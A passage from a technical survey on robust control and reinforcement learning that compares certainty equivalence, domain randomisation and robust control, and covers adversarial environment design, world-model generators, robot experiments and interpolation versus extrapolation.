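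$\mathrm{FI}$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much information one experiment gives about the unknown parameters, so its inverse is large where estimates are poor. $H$ measures how steeply the cost rises when the engineer designs the controller for slightly wrong parameters. The product of $H$ and this inverse is large only for errors that are likely and that raise the cost sharply. The trace $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the eigenvalues, $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector, and $d$ is the number of unknown parameters.

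Suppose there are three unknown parameters and the product is a diagonal matrix with eigenvalues 10, 1 and 1. The trace is 12, while $d$ times the norm is $3 \times 10 = 30$. With 100 experiments the leading terms are 0.12 and 0.30, and robust control would need 250 experiments to bring its term down to 0.12. Its bound is larger because it treats all three directions as if each had the largest eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues were 4, 4 and 4, both numbers would be 12. The ratio between the two terms is largest when one kind of error dominates, and it never exceeds $d$. With the constants from the theorems included, the bounds for eigenvalues 10, 1 and 1 at 95 per cent confidence are about 1,660/N and 4,280/N, which is nearly the same ratio as before.

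Domain randomisation matches certainty equivalence here only because its range shrinks as data accumulate. For a general sampling distribution, the bound has an additional term proportional to $\operatorname{tr}(V H)$, where $V$ is the covariance of the distribution. The width of the ellipsoid shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so this term shrinks as $1/N$. If an engineer keeps the original range as more data arrive, the term stays constant and the bound stops improving.

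### Why caution can win when data are scarce

These rates apply only once there are enough experiments. With fewer, a controller designed as if the estimate were exact can fail to stabilise the true system. In an example from Fujinami and colleagues, the state is a single number that grows by 5 per cent per step without control ($A = 1.05$, $B = 1$), and the cost function penalises control heavily. Suppose the engineer knows $B$ but estimates $A$ as 1.01. The best controller for the estimated system is $K = -0.0424$, which would multiply the state by $1.01 - 0.0424 = 0.968$ each step and so shrink it towards zero. In the true system, the same controller multiplies the state by $1.05 - 0.0424 = 1.0076$ each step, so the state grows without limit and the cost is infinite.

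A controller designed for the more pessimistic value $A = 1.10$ has $K = -0.195$ and multiplies the true state by 0.855 per step. Its cost is finite, about 29 per cent above the optimum. Robust control over all or part of the interval from 0.3 to 1.8 always selects a stabilising controller if the range contains the true value, because every other controller has infinite regret somewhere in that range.

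The theory reflects this in the *burn-in*, the number of experiments after which a bound holds. Let $P$ be the matrix that gives the optimal cost. Its norm is larger for systems that are harder to control. The burn-in for certainty equivalence grows with $\lVert P\rVert^{10}$. For robust control it grows with the larger of $\lVert P\rVert^{4}$ and $1/r^2$, where $r$ is a distance from the true parameters. For any set of systems within that distance, a controller designed for one member stabilises them all. In the example above, a general formula guarantees only $r = 2 \times 10^{-13}$, but a direct calculation gives 0.75, so robust control may need far less data than the formula suggests.

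Parts of this comparison are unproven. Earlier research had shown that no method can beat the rate with the trace, and Fujinami and colleagues proved that domain randomisation achieves it. For robust control they proved only an upper bound, so it remains a conjecture that its larger leading term is unavoidable. They also conjecture that the burn-in for domain randomisation lies between those of the other two methods. The burn-in they could prove for it is longer than the one for certainty equivalence, because they could not rule out a controller that does well on average but very badly near the true system.

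Their simulations support both conjectures. In 500 repetitions with a three-dimensional linear system, robust control and domain randomisation needed fewer experiments than certainty equivalence to stabilise it. With more data, domain randomisation overtook robust control and matched certainty equivalence. Domain randomisation and certainty equivalence, the only two methods tested on a simulated pendulum, ranked in the same order there. All the proofs assume that the true system is linear, so they do not cover a simulator that omits part of the physics.

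### The number of samples depends on the shape of the set

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* that training a robust policy can take more or less data than training an ordinary one, depending on how the engineer measures distance from the nominal environment.

They consider tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$. Rewards much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away count for little. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) calls $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon. The learner samples next states from a simulator of the nominal environment, and the uncertainty set is an (s,a)-rectangular ball of radius $\sigma$. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

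| Objective | Samples needed for an error of $\epsilon$ | Compared with ordinary learning, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary return | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$ | 1 |
| Worst case, total variation | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\epsilon^2}$ | 0.1 for $\sigma = 0.1$ |
| Worst case, chi-squared | at most $\dfrac{SA(1+\sigma)}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$ | about 100 for $\sigma = 1$ |

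For total variation, Shi and colleagues proved a matching lower bound over almost the whole range of $\sigma$, so the saving is real. The finite-horizon formula given earlier for total variation gave a larger sample count than ordinary learning needs, but it was only an upper bound. For chi-squared sets, the upper and lower bounds match when $\sigma$ is about 1, so no method can avoid the hundredfold increase there. For much larger sets, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to $\sigma$. For some radii in between, the exact number is still unknown.

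Total variation makes learning easier because it brings the values of states closer together, so errors in the estimated probabilities of reaching them matter less. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the worst case can send the system from any state to the worst state with a probability of up to 0.1 at every step. The advantage of a good state then lasts only about ten steps, and the values of any two states differ by at most about 10, compared with up to 100 in ordinary learning.

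Chi-squared distance measures changes relative to the nominal probability, so rare events matter. Suppose a push makes the cart fall with probability 0.0001. In a chi-squared ball with $\sigma = 1$, the worst case raises this to about 0.0101, but a nominal probability of zero stays at zero. The learner therefore has to find out whether the fall can happen at all, and 1,000 samples will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. With total variation and $\sigma = 0.1$, the worst-case probability is about 0.1 whether the nominal probability is 0.0001 or zero, so missing the rare fall hardly matters.

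The reduction in samples under total variation applies to a less demanding objective. A policy that plans as if any step could send it to the worst state gives little weight to rewards 50 steps away. Such a policy can therefore take few samples to learn and still have a high nominal loss.

### Sets that make the calculation intractable

An engineer can check a policy on three pole lengths by evaluating it three times. Checking becomes difficult when an environment consists of many linked choices. If the choice in each state is separate from the others, which is the rectangularity condition described earlier, the worst-case calculation stays manageable. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) reports that, without any condition on the set of environments, even computing the worst-case cost of one given policy is NP-hard, and so is approximating it. The engineer may therefore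 be unable to check a policy, let alone find the best one.

Even simple links between states can make the best policy hard to compute. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) studies the case where at most $D$ states deviate from their nominal transitions, which is realistic if faults are rare. Finding the best policy is then NP-hard, even when the possible deviations in each state lie on a line between two points. With 100 states and ten deviations, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose the states that deviate.

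Minimising the largest regret can be harder than maximising the worst-case return, and an exact solution may be impractical to compute. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the regret problem is NP-hard even for (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty sets, for which the robust Bellman update finds the best worst-case return efficiently.

These results concern the hardest problems in each class, so a particular robot's problem may still be easy. But they help explain why engineers often prefer averages, which they can estimate from random draws without searching every combination. In the linear setting, too, certainty equivalence and domain randomisation can use ordinary gradient descent, whereas robust control needs matrix methods that take a lot of computation even when the controller observes the whole state.

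### Ranges that no policy can cover

Training on the one-number system can also fail in ways that more data or computing power can't fix. Suppose $A$ stays at 1.05 but $B$, the effect of the control signal, ranges from −1 to 1. At $B = 0$ the control has no effect, so the state grows whatever the controller does. Each end of the range is easy to control separately, but no single $K$ stabilises both, because $B = 1$ requires a $K$ between −2.05 and −0.05 and $B = -1$ requires a $K$ between 0.05 and 2.05.

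Every fixed $K$ therefore has infinite cost on part of the range. Its average cost over a uniform distribution is also infinite, so the objective cannot be used to compare controllers. The algorithm of Fujinami and colleagues uses only the sampled systems that the current controller already stabilises. This works if the controller can gradually come to stabilise the rest. Here no single $K$ can stabilise every system, so the algorithm would improve the controller for one sign of $B$ and leave out the systems with the other.

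Giving a policy memory can remove a contradiction, as it did for the carts with reversed motors. Whether conditions are incompatible therefore depends on which policies the engineer allows as well as on the range of conditions.

Impossible combinations can be hard to notice when there are many parameters. Drawing each parameter independently may pair a heavy robot with motors that no manufacturer would use in it. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns that implausible or inconsistent combinations can teach a policy the wrong invariances, and recommends sampling with plausible dependencies between parameters.

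Training can also fail on a range that some policy could handle, because the learner never makes any initial progress. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) avoids this by multiplying all the ranges by a number that starts at 0, meaning no variation, and can rise to 1. The number rises by 0.01 after an episode in which the robot stays upright and follows the commanded speed closely enough, and otherwise falls by 0.01, so reaching the full ranges takes at least 100 successful episodes. Gradual widening cannot help if no policy works on the full range, but a number that stops rising well below 1 would be a useful warning of this.

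### Speed and precision on robots

The most direct measurements of nominal loss come from drone racing. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained policies for two drones, one with 3-inch and one with 5-inch propellers, to fly a figure-eight course through gates. They measured each drone's parameters, then randomly varied nearly all of them by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent in either direction. They also trained a "general" policy on ranges covering both drones. The table gives average rewards from 1,000 simulated runs with the measured parameters and from three real flights of 12 seconds each.

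| Variation in training | 3-inch: simulation | 3-inch: real | 5-inch: simulation | 5-inch: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **78.6** | 8.1 | **99.4** | 13.0 |
| 10% | 77.6 | **59.7** | 92.8 | **72.2** |
| 20% | 69.0 | 55.6 | 88.3 | 71.3 |
| 30% | 60.0 | 53.6 | 74.0 | 62.9 |
| General | 64.7 | 49.3 | 76.8 | 61.1 |

In the nominal simulation, increasing the variation from zero to 30 per cent reduced the reward by about a quarter on both drones. It also reduced the crash rate, from 0.6 to 0 per cent on one drone and from 2.0 to 0.1 per cent on the other. But the policies trained without variation could not complete the course on the real drones. Among those that could, increasing the variation from 10 to 30 per cent reduced the average speed by about 10 per cent on the smaller drone and 19 per cent on the larger one. The best amount of variation also depends on the measure. On the larger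 drone, the 20 per cent policy flew through slightly more gates than the 10 per cent policy but earned slightly less reward.

In simulation, every policy tuned to one drone crashed on the other in at least 99.8 per cent of runs, even when it was trained with 30 per cent variation. The general policy crashed in 5.4 per cent of runs on the smaller drone and 1.2 per cent on the larger.

The general policy also scored higher in simulation than the 30 per cent policies, although it had to fly both drones. This may be because its ranges kept each drone's four motors similar to one another, whereas the percentage method varied each motor's parameters separately and so produced more lopsided drones. If so, the width of a range is a poor guide to the nominal loss it causes unless one also knows which combinations of parameters it contains. Ferede and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they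 flew only one trained network per setting, so small differences may be due to chance.

They also gave the policy past states, past actions or the true parameters as extra inputs. None clearly improved the policy's reward in training. This is surprising, because knowing the parameters should let a policy avoid some unnecessary caution. They suggest that longer training or different settings might change the result.

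*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compares three training ranges for a 100-kilogram walking robot. The narrow range varied link masses by up to 20 per cent, the middle one by up to 40 and the wide one by up to 60, with similar changes to other parameters. In the nominal simulation, the typical error in forward speed fell from 0.345 metres per second with the narrow range to 0.201 with the middle one, then rose to 0.265 with the wide one. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed.

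The wide range reduced precision, but the narrow range performed worst. The nominal test ran in a different simulator from the one used for training, which may explain why too little variation was harmful even in that test. When Cha and colleagues tested the middle range with parameters up to 10 per cent beyond its limits, the success rate fell from 94.1 to 89.5 per cent. They did not report this test for the other two ranges, so it is unknown how much extra robustness the wide range provided.

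Their own method avoided most of this trade-off. It replaced nearly all the parameter variation with random joint-torque disturbances generated by a neural network. It succeeded in 99.7 per cent of runs within the ranges and 98.4 per cent beyond them, and its nominal forward-speed error was only 0.134 metres per second.

### When variation improves ordinary performance

Other experiments found no loss. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) compares policies trained with and without variation. In simulation, the policy trained without variation was slightly slower and survived about as often, even though it was tested without random disturbances or sensor noise. When that policy controlled the real bicycle, the bicycle shook violently and fell at once. The simulated comparison used 4,000 runs but only one random seed, so the small difference in speed is weak evidence. The comparison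 still suggests that training with variation did little harm to performance.

Variation can also prevent a network from memorising its training data, and so improve its performance on new examples. *Robot Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance from Randomly Positioned External Cameras* (2026) reports how well a network's predictions overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without most of the random changes to its camera images, the network scored 0.898 on the training data but only 0.570 on validation data. With them, it scored 0.909 on validation data.

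*AffordSim* (2026) varied the positions of objects in simulated demonstrations, then tested the policies on a real robot that had to put a banana on a plate. In every test, the object's position varied within a 10-centimetre window. The best policy succeeded in 1 of 10 trials after training with fixed positions, 3 after training with the same 10-centimetre window, 5 with a 20-centimetre window and 4 with a 30-centimetre window. Training on a wider window than the test window seemed to help, but widening it beyond 20 centimetres did not seem to help further.

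The number of demonstrations had to grow with the square of the window's width to keep them equally dense, from 300 at 10 centimetres to 1,200 at 20 and 2,700 at 30. The improvement may therefore come as much from the additional data as from the wider range. With ten trials, the difference between four and five successes also means little. Widening the window from 20 to 30 centimetres more than doubled the data but did not measurably improve any of the policies tested.

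## Searching for the environments worth adding

As the banana experiment suggested, widening a range can take much more data without improving the policy. An engineer with a limited budget would rather train in environments the current policy can still learn from. Methods that search for such environments fall between training on a few fixed ones and covering a whole range evenly. They all repeatedly train the policy for a while, then choose where to train next by measuring something in a number of candidate environments, though they differ in what they measure.

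### Widening a range when the policy can handle its edge

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) introduced *automatic domain randomisation* for OpenAI's successor to its 2018 robot hand. Training starts in a single environment, with the parameters set to values measured on the real robot. The algorithm then adjusts the lower and upper limits of each parameter separately. To test a limit, it fixes the parameter there, draws the others from their current ranges and runs the policy. After enough runs, it moves the limit outwards by a fixed step if the average number of successes has reached an upper threshold, or back if the average has fallen to a lower threshold.

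Suppose the cart's pole lengths range from 0.45 to 0.60. The algorithm would test poles of exactly 0.60 with various masses and push forces. If enough of them stayed up, it would extend the range to, say, 0.62. Each parameter's range is adjusted separately, so the others can still widen when one parameter is difficult, which they couldn't do if a single number scaled all the ranges.

The researchers first tested the method on turning a block to a series of target orientations, with at most 50 successes per trial. The table gives averages from 500 simulated trials and ten trials on the real hand.

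| Training | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, after 15 hours | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic ranges, after 4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic ranges, after 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest and largest run | **46.7** | **32.0** |

The fairest comparison is between the two 14-day policies, which differ only in their training environments. The hand-tuned policy had a small advantage in the simulated test because the test used the hand-tuned ranges, but on the real hand it achieved only a fifth as many successes as the other policy. Hand-tuned ranges also became outdated when the hardware changed. OpenAI's 2018 policy averaged 18.8 successes on the original hand but only 4.0 after engineers modified it. The last row is weaker evidence for the method because that policy also had more training and computing power.

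For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the moves and the hand had to carry them out. The best policy completed a full sequence of 43 moves in two of ten trials when the cube had built-in sensors, and in none of ten when the policy relied on cameras alone. Training took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience. Akkaya and colleagues also found, in simulation, that policies trained on wide ranges from the start learned more slowly than one whose ranges grew during training.

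The rule can miss two kinds of failure. It moves each limit based on results at the edge of the range, so it could easily miss a policy that fails only in the middle, at pole lengths near 0.52. It also tests one limit at a time. If a policy fails only when five independent parameters are all in the top tenth of their ranges, a test that fixes one of them at its upper limit will produce that failure about once in 10,000 runs.

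### Lowest return and largest regret

A more direct way to find weaknesses is to train an *adversary*, a second learner that chooses environments and earns more when the policy earns less. This can go badly wrong if the adversary can choose an environment that no policy can solve, like the mazes with unreachable goals mentioned earlier. Suppose it can pick any of four carts, one of which has its motor disconnected:

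| Environment | Current return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 0.25 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Length 0.60 | 55 | 90 | **35** |
| Length 0.75 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Motor disconnected | **5** | 5 | 0 |

An adversary that minimizes return picks the cart without a motor. Training there leaves the return at 5, so the adversary picks the same cart in every later round, and the policy never trains on the poles where it could improve. An adversary that maximizes regret picks the pole of length 0.60. If training raises the return there to 80, the regret falls to 10 and the adversary moves on to the pole of length 0.75.

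PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2020, works in this second way. It trains another policy alongside the first to estimate the best possible return. If the game between the first policy and the adversary reaches an equilibrium, that policy has the smallest possible maximum regret.

Its successors mostly replace the adversary or the estimate. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) describes two of them. Prioritized Level Replay revisits environments with high learning potential more often, and ACCEL makes small edits to such environments to gradually build harder ones. Both need a stand-in for regret because exact regret requires the optimal policy, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out. One common stand-in compares the agent's highest return so far in an environment with the return it now expects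 there. This works poorly for an environment the agent has never solved, because the agent's best return is low and the environment looks unsolvable.

*Learnability* does not require an estimate of the best return. It scores each environment by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate, and so favours environments that the agent solves sometimes but not always. The score is highest, at 0.25, when $p$ is one half, and it is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. The cart without a motor therefore scores zero, but so does any solvable cart on which the agent has not yet succeeded.

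It is still unclear how much of the benefit comes from measuring regret. In *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025), agents sometimes did as well or better on new environments when the search chose training environments only for being unlike earlier ones. This suggests that part of the gain from regret-based search may come from variety. The paper's full method combines novelty with regret and outperformed earlier algorithms. The regret estimate in *TRACED* (2025) also includes how badly the agent predicts what will happen next and how much training in one environment helps in others. In simulated maze navigation and two-legged walking, the method outperformed earlier ones with half as many training updates.

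### Leaving out what no policy can solve

Regret and worst-case return are different goals, and an engineer who wants the best worst case may not be satisfied with a small maximum regret. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, keep the worst case but exclude environments in which even the best policy would return less than a threshold $\lambda$:

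$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{e \in U,\; J^*(e) \ge \lambda} \; J(\pi, e).$$

In practice, the adversary may still choose an excluded environment but receives a large penalty. With $\lambda = 50$, the search in the example above would pick the pole of length 0.75, where the return is lowest among the solvable carts. With $\lambda = 80$, it would exclude that pole too, and the policy would have no protection against it. The engineer therefore has to set the threshold based on what they know about the real task.

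The researchers demonstrate the difference in a grid world where a small platform stands in lava. The policy loses one point per step, for up to 20 steps, until it reaches a goal that it cannot see. If it steps into the lava, the run ends and it loses 15 points. The adversary places the goal, possibly in the lava. Against an adversary that minimises return, the policy learned to jump into the lava at once, losing 15 points instead of the 20 it would lose by searching without finding the goal. The policy learned the same behaviour under domain randomisation, because most of the possible goal positions were in the lava.

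The regret-seeking adversary mostly chose reachable goals but sometimes chose unreachable ones. This is probably because a policy that searches for all 20 steps loses five points more than one that jumps immediately, so even an unreachable goal can produce some regret. An unsolvable environment is guaranteed to produce no regret only if every policy does equally badly there. Lanier and colleagues' method had the best worst-case return over the reachable goals.

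They then tested it on three simulated robots, a cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker, with an adversary that controlled random horizontal pushes on the robot's torso. Some pushes made progress practically impossible, and training against the lowest return consistently failed. Excluding the impossible cases gave strong worst-case returns at all nine combinations of robot and threshold. Domain randomisation and regret-based training also did well at a few of these combinations.

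The search has to train a separate policy for every candidate environment just to find out whether that environment is solvable. It also draws candidates at random, which is adequate for the two numbers that described the pushes but would be inefficient for many parameters. Checking the results took even more work, because the researchers trained seven policies for each of 121 settings, or 847 per robot, to establish which settings were solvable.

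### Searching among learned variations

All these searches vary a list of parameters, but some environments are hard to describe that way because they include things like the shape of a mug, which a few numbers can't easily capture. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) presents DRAGEN, which uses a collection of example environments to learn how they vary.

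One network compresses each example, such as a picture or a 3D object, into a short list of numbers called a *latent vector*, and another turns latent vectors back into environments. A small change to the vector usually gives a plausible variation of the original. A third network predicts the current policy's cost from the vector, and training limits how steeply this prediction can change as the vector changes. Two environments with very different predicted costs must therefore be far apart in the latent space, so distance in that space roughly reflects differences that matter for the task.

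The uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball around the training examples. It contains every distribution that one can reach by moving the examples by a limited average distance. An average of 0.1 would allow moving all of them by 0.1, or a tenth of them by 1. Unlike a Kullback–Leibler ball, it can include environments that had probability zero in the training data. Searching the ball exactly is intractable, so the algorithm puts a price $\kappa$ on distance instead and, starting from a training example $z_0$, looks for

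$$\max_{z} \; \big[\, \tilde{C}(z) - \kappa\, d(z, z_0) \,\big],$$

where $\tilde{C}(z)$ is the predicted cost and $d$ the distance in latent space. It follows the slope of this expression uphill, converts the resulting vector into a new environment, adds that to the training set and retrains all the networks and the policy. The experiments repeated this 30 times.

In one of them, a policy had to swing up a pendulum using a camera mounted on the pendulum, which faced a picture with a coloured ellipse as a landmark. The landmarks in the 200 training pictures were central and of normal size. A score of 1 corresponds to a policy given the pendulum's true state.

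| Landmark | No added pictures | Pictures with pixel noise | DRAGEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | **0.892** | **0.892** | 0.858 |
| Closer to the centre | 0.359 | 0.357 | **0.432** |
| Farther from the centre | 0.517 | 0.499 | **0.577** |
| Smaller | 0.714 | 0.699 | **0.761** |
| Larger | 0.669 | 0.681 | **0.740** |

The search lowered performance by about 0.03 under training conditions and raised it by roughly 0.05 to 0.07 elsewhere. Moving a landmark still hurt performance badly. In a related task with handwritten digits as landmarks, random changes to the latent vectors did worse than the directed search for all seven digits, though only negligibly for the digit 3. The gain therefore did not come only from having a learned generator.

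For the second task, grasping, Ren and Majumdar trained policies on 255 simulated objects and tested three policies per method on a real arm with 40 household objects. The DRAGEN policies picked up 39, 39 and 38 objects. Policies trained with domain randomisation, which assembled new training objects from random simple shapes, picked up 36 each, and those trained without added objects picked up 34, 34 and 33. In simulation, adding the randomly assembled shapes lowered success on the training objects, perhaps because so few of the shapes resembled real objects. DRAGEN's theoretical guarantee covers the predicted cost, so its usefulness depends on the predictor's accuracy.

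### Sampling where a model predicts worst

An engineer who does not yet know the task can still train a *world model*, a network that learns to predict what will follow each action. Once the model is accurate, the engineer can train policies for many tasks inside it without collecting more data. In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023) ask which environments the data should come from. They cannot measure return or regret, because without a task there is no reward.

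They prove that the model's errors limit the regret. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let $\Delta$ be the average total variation distance between predicted and true next states in an environment, under an exploration policy that seeks out the largest errors. The best policy according to the world model then has a regret there of at most

$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta.$$

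With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is 39,600. The largest possible return is 100, so the bound is informative only if $\Delta$ is below about 0.0025. The bound is more useful as a reason for a selection rule than as a guarantee. The rule is to lower the maximum regret by reducing the model's error where it is largest. The proof also assumes that the model represents the state well enough and that training finds the best policy within the model.

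The WAKER algorithm has no access to the true error, so it trains several prediction networks and uses their disagreement as a proxy. It samples a fifth of the environments uniformly, so that it eventually visits all of them, and favors high disagreement when choosing the rest. The table gives scores on the worst ten of 100 random environments after six days of training.

| Task | Uniform sampling | Most complex environment only | WAKER |
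|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks, simple robot | 0.397 | 0.240 | **0.711** |
| Sorting blocks, car | 0.665 | 0.041 | **0.894** |
| Walking on rough ground | 749 | 543 | **818** |
| Hopping on rough ground | 279 | 223 | **342** |

Training only in the most complex environment was worst on all four tasks. A hand-made schedule that favoured complex environments came close to WAKER on rough ground but scored only 0.482 and 0.624 on block sorting, apparently because it left out too many simpler arrangements. WAKER also helped beyond the training range. With one block more than any training environment contained, the simple robot averaged 0.530 across its tasks with WAKER and 0.329 with uniform sampling. The advantage depended on good exploration. When the simple robot moved at random while collecting data, it scored close to zero on the worst block-sorting environments, no matter how Rigter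 and colleagues chose the training environments.

### Discovering environments for prediction

*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) applies the same idea to prediction problems. The method creates environments by transforming the training data, for example by rotating pictures, and learns the predictor jointly with a probability distribution over the transformations. The paper combines this with several existing training methods that normally need a fixed set of environments.

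One test uses coloured digits whose colour usually agrees with the label in training and usually disagrees with it in the test. A standard method scored 66.8 per cent with its usual two training environments and 72.3 per cent with learned ones. Choosing two more contrasting environments by hand gave 72.2 per cent, so the search did about as well as a designer who knew what to vary. With rotated digits, accuracy at the worst angle rose from 65.8 to 94.2 per cent, but the two methods did not have the same training data. The standard method trained only on rotations of 0 and 90 degrees, while the adaptive one could draw on all five test angles and ended up using them about equally, so it was not tested on unseen angles.

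Matymov and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to specify the family of transformations. Their method can find useful rotations because they included rotations in that family.

### Every search stays inside its generator

The methods described so far make better use of the kinds of variation that the designer built into the simulator, but none of them can add a new kind. Automatic domain randomisation can widen the range of a friction coefficient but cannot add friction to a simulator that has none. Regret, learnability and model error can be used to rank only the environments that the generator can produce, so when a search finds no remaining weakness, that result covers only those environments.

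A policy can still handle conditions that the search behind its training did not cover. Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on their robot hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy had never trained with any of these, but it managed several moves under each. They did not measure how much performance fell. The simulator had also varied friction and applied random disturbances, so a glove or a poke was not entirely new to the policy.

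A stronger reply is that a learned generator need not be limited to a designer's list. Waymo (2026) describes a world model for its driverless cars that builds on Genie 3, a general video-based model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's model generates matching camera and lidar (laser distance) data for situations that its cars have never recorded, including a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant on the road. Engineers can request such scenes in ordinary language, whereas with a conventional simulator someone would have to model each one first. Waymo gives examples but reports no measurements of how training or testing in these scenes changes how its cars drive.

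*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started with a robot policy trained only on human demonstrations and trained it further inside a video model that predicts what the robot's camera will see after each action. A second AI model judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded. The table compares the resulting policy's success rates on a real robot arm with those of the starting policy and of a policy trained further in a conventional simulator.

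| Task | Demonstrations only | Conventional simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | **58%** |
| Close the drawer | 62% | **74%** | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 32% | **72%** |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 40% | **78%** |

The three wins are more striking because the conventional simulator included copies of these exact set-ups, while the world-model training did not include these tasks. But the two policies trained with different rewards, so the simulators may not account for the whole difference. The tests are good evidence that a learned model can be more realistic than a hand-built one, but they took place on an ordinary robot bench, so they don't show how a policy copes with conditions that nobody has recorded.

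*RoboScape-R* (2025) comes closer to addressing that question. Policies trained in its world model did significantly better in unfamiliar scenes than policies trained in a physics simulator. But the simulator policies were trained in a single environment, so variety alone might explain the result. The tests also took place in simulation. *GeniWorld* (2026) likewise reports that varied trajectories from a world model made policies more robust in complex environments. That world model was trained on a limited number of real demonstrations.

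### Realistic pictures and wrong consequences

A generator that can depict a situation may still mispredict what happens next. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) found that a video model reproduced arm movements accurately but was less accurate about how objects respond to contact. The model scored policies too low when their actions were familiar and too high when they were unfamiliar, but it still ranked the policies correctly. *Ctrl-World* (2025) also reports accurate rankings, using a model trained on 95,000 robot trajectories in 564 scenes.

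Correct rankings are enough for choosing between finished policies but not for training, because a learner pursues whatever the model rewards, including unfamiliar actions that would fail on a real robot. An adversary searching the same model for the lowest return may miss dangerous situations that the model wrongly predicts to be harmless, or settle on failures that exist only in the model. Sharma and colleagues account for some of these errors by retraining the world model on recordings of the policy's real runs.

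*GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a model's ability to replay recorded videos does not show that it can evaluate policies, so it compares success and failure in generated runs with those on a physical robot. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) applies a similar check to new conditions. It uses an image editor to add soft toys that the policies had never seen, such as a purple octopus, and runs the policies in the generated scenes. It then recreates the scenes with real objects to test the predictions.

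The reply to the objection is partly right. A learned generator can express far more than a list of masses and frictions, but its range depends on the videos it learned from, and a person or a search procedure still has to prompt it for a tornado. The generated scenes are also hardest to check where they would be most useful, because researchers cannot easily arrange for a tornado to cross the road in front of a car, as they can buy a purple octopus and put it on a table.

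## Between and beyond the observed environments

Whichever training environments an engineer chooses, the trained system will meet conditions that lie between them (interpolation) or beyond them (extrapolation). Researchers use both terms in two senses, and a guarantee for one sense does not carry over to the other.

### Two meanings of "between"

In *parameter space*, a pole of length 0.50 lies between poles of 0.25 and 0.75. In the *space of data distributions*, an environment lies between two others if its data are a mixture of theirs, with some share of the examples coming from each. If $p^e$ is the distribution of data in environment $e$, a mixture has the form

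$$p^{\lambda} = \sum_e \lambda_e\, p^e, \qquad \lambda_e \ge 0, \quad \sum_e \lambda_e = 1.$$

Suppose the engineer times the swing of two pendulums, each a small weight on a light rod. The 0.25-metre pendulum takes 1.00 seconds for a full swing and the 0.75-metre one takes 1.74. In an equal mixture of the two sets of measurements, half the values are near 1.00 and half are near 1.74. A 0.50-metre pendulum takes 1.42 seconds, which appears in neither set, so mixing the two sets in any proportion can't produce its data.

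Mixtures work well for changes in how often familiar cases occur. Suppose 10 per cent of the patients at hospital A and 30 per cent at hospital B have diabetes, and the hospitals are otherwise alike. An equal mixture of their records looks like the records of a real third hospital where 20 per cent have diabetes. Mixtures suit a change of pole length less well, because it alters the cases themselves. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, analyse mixtures, but note that interpolating parameters would be more natural for someone with a model of how the data arise.

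With several parameters, a new setting can also fall inside every training range without lying between the observed settings, that is, in their *convex hull*, the set of all their weighted averages. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, define extrapolation as leaving the convex hull, and point out that new examples with many dimensions nearly always do so. If an engineer draws 20 settings of ten parameters uniformly from a box, even the centre of the box has only a 50% chance of lying in their hull. Many tests within the training ranges therefore count as extrapolation by this definition.

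### Guarding against every mixture

Let $R_e(f)$ be the *risk* of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, meaning its average error there. To draw an example from a mixture, one can first pick an environment with probability $\lambda_e$ and then draw an example from it. The risk on the mixture is therefore the weighted average $\sum_e \lambda_e R_e(f)$. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and it equals that number when the worst environment gets all the weight. So

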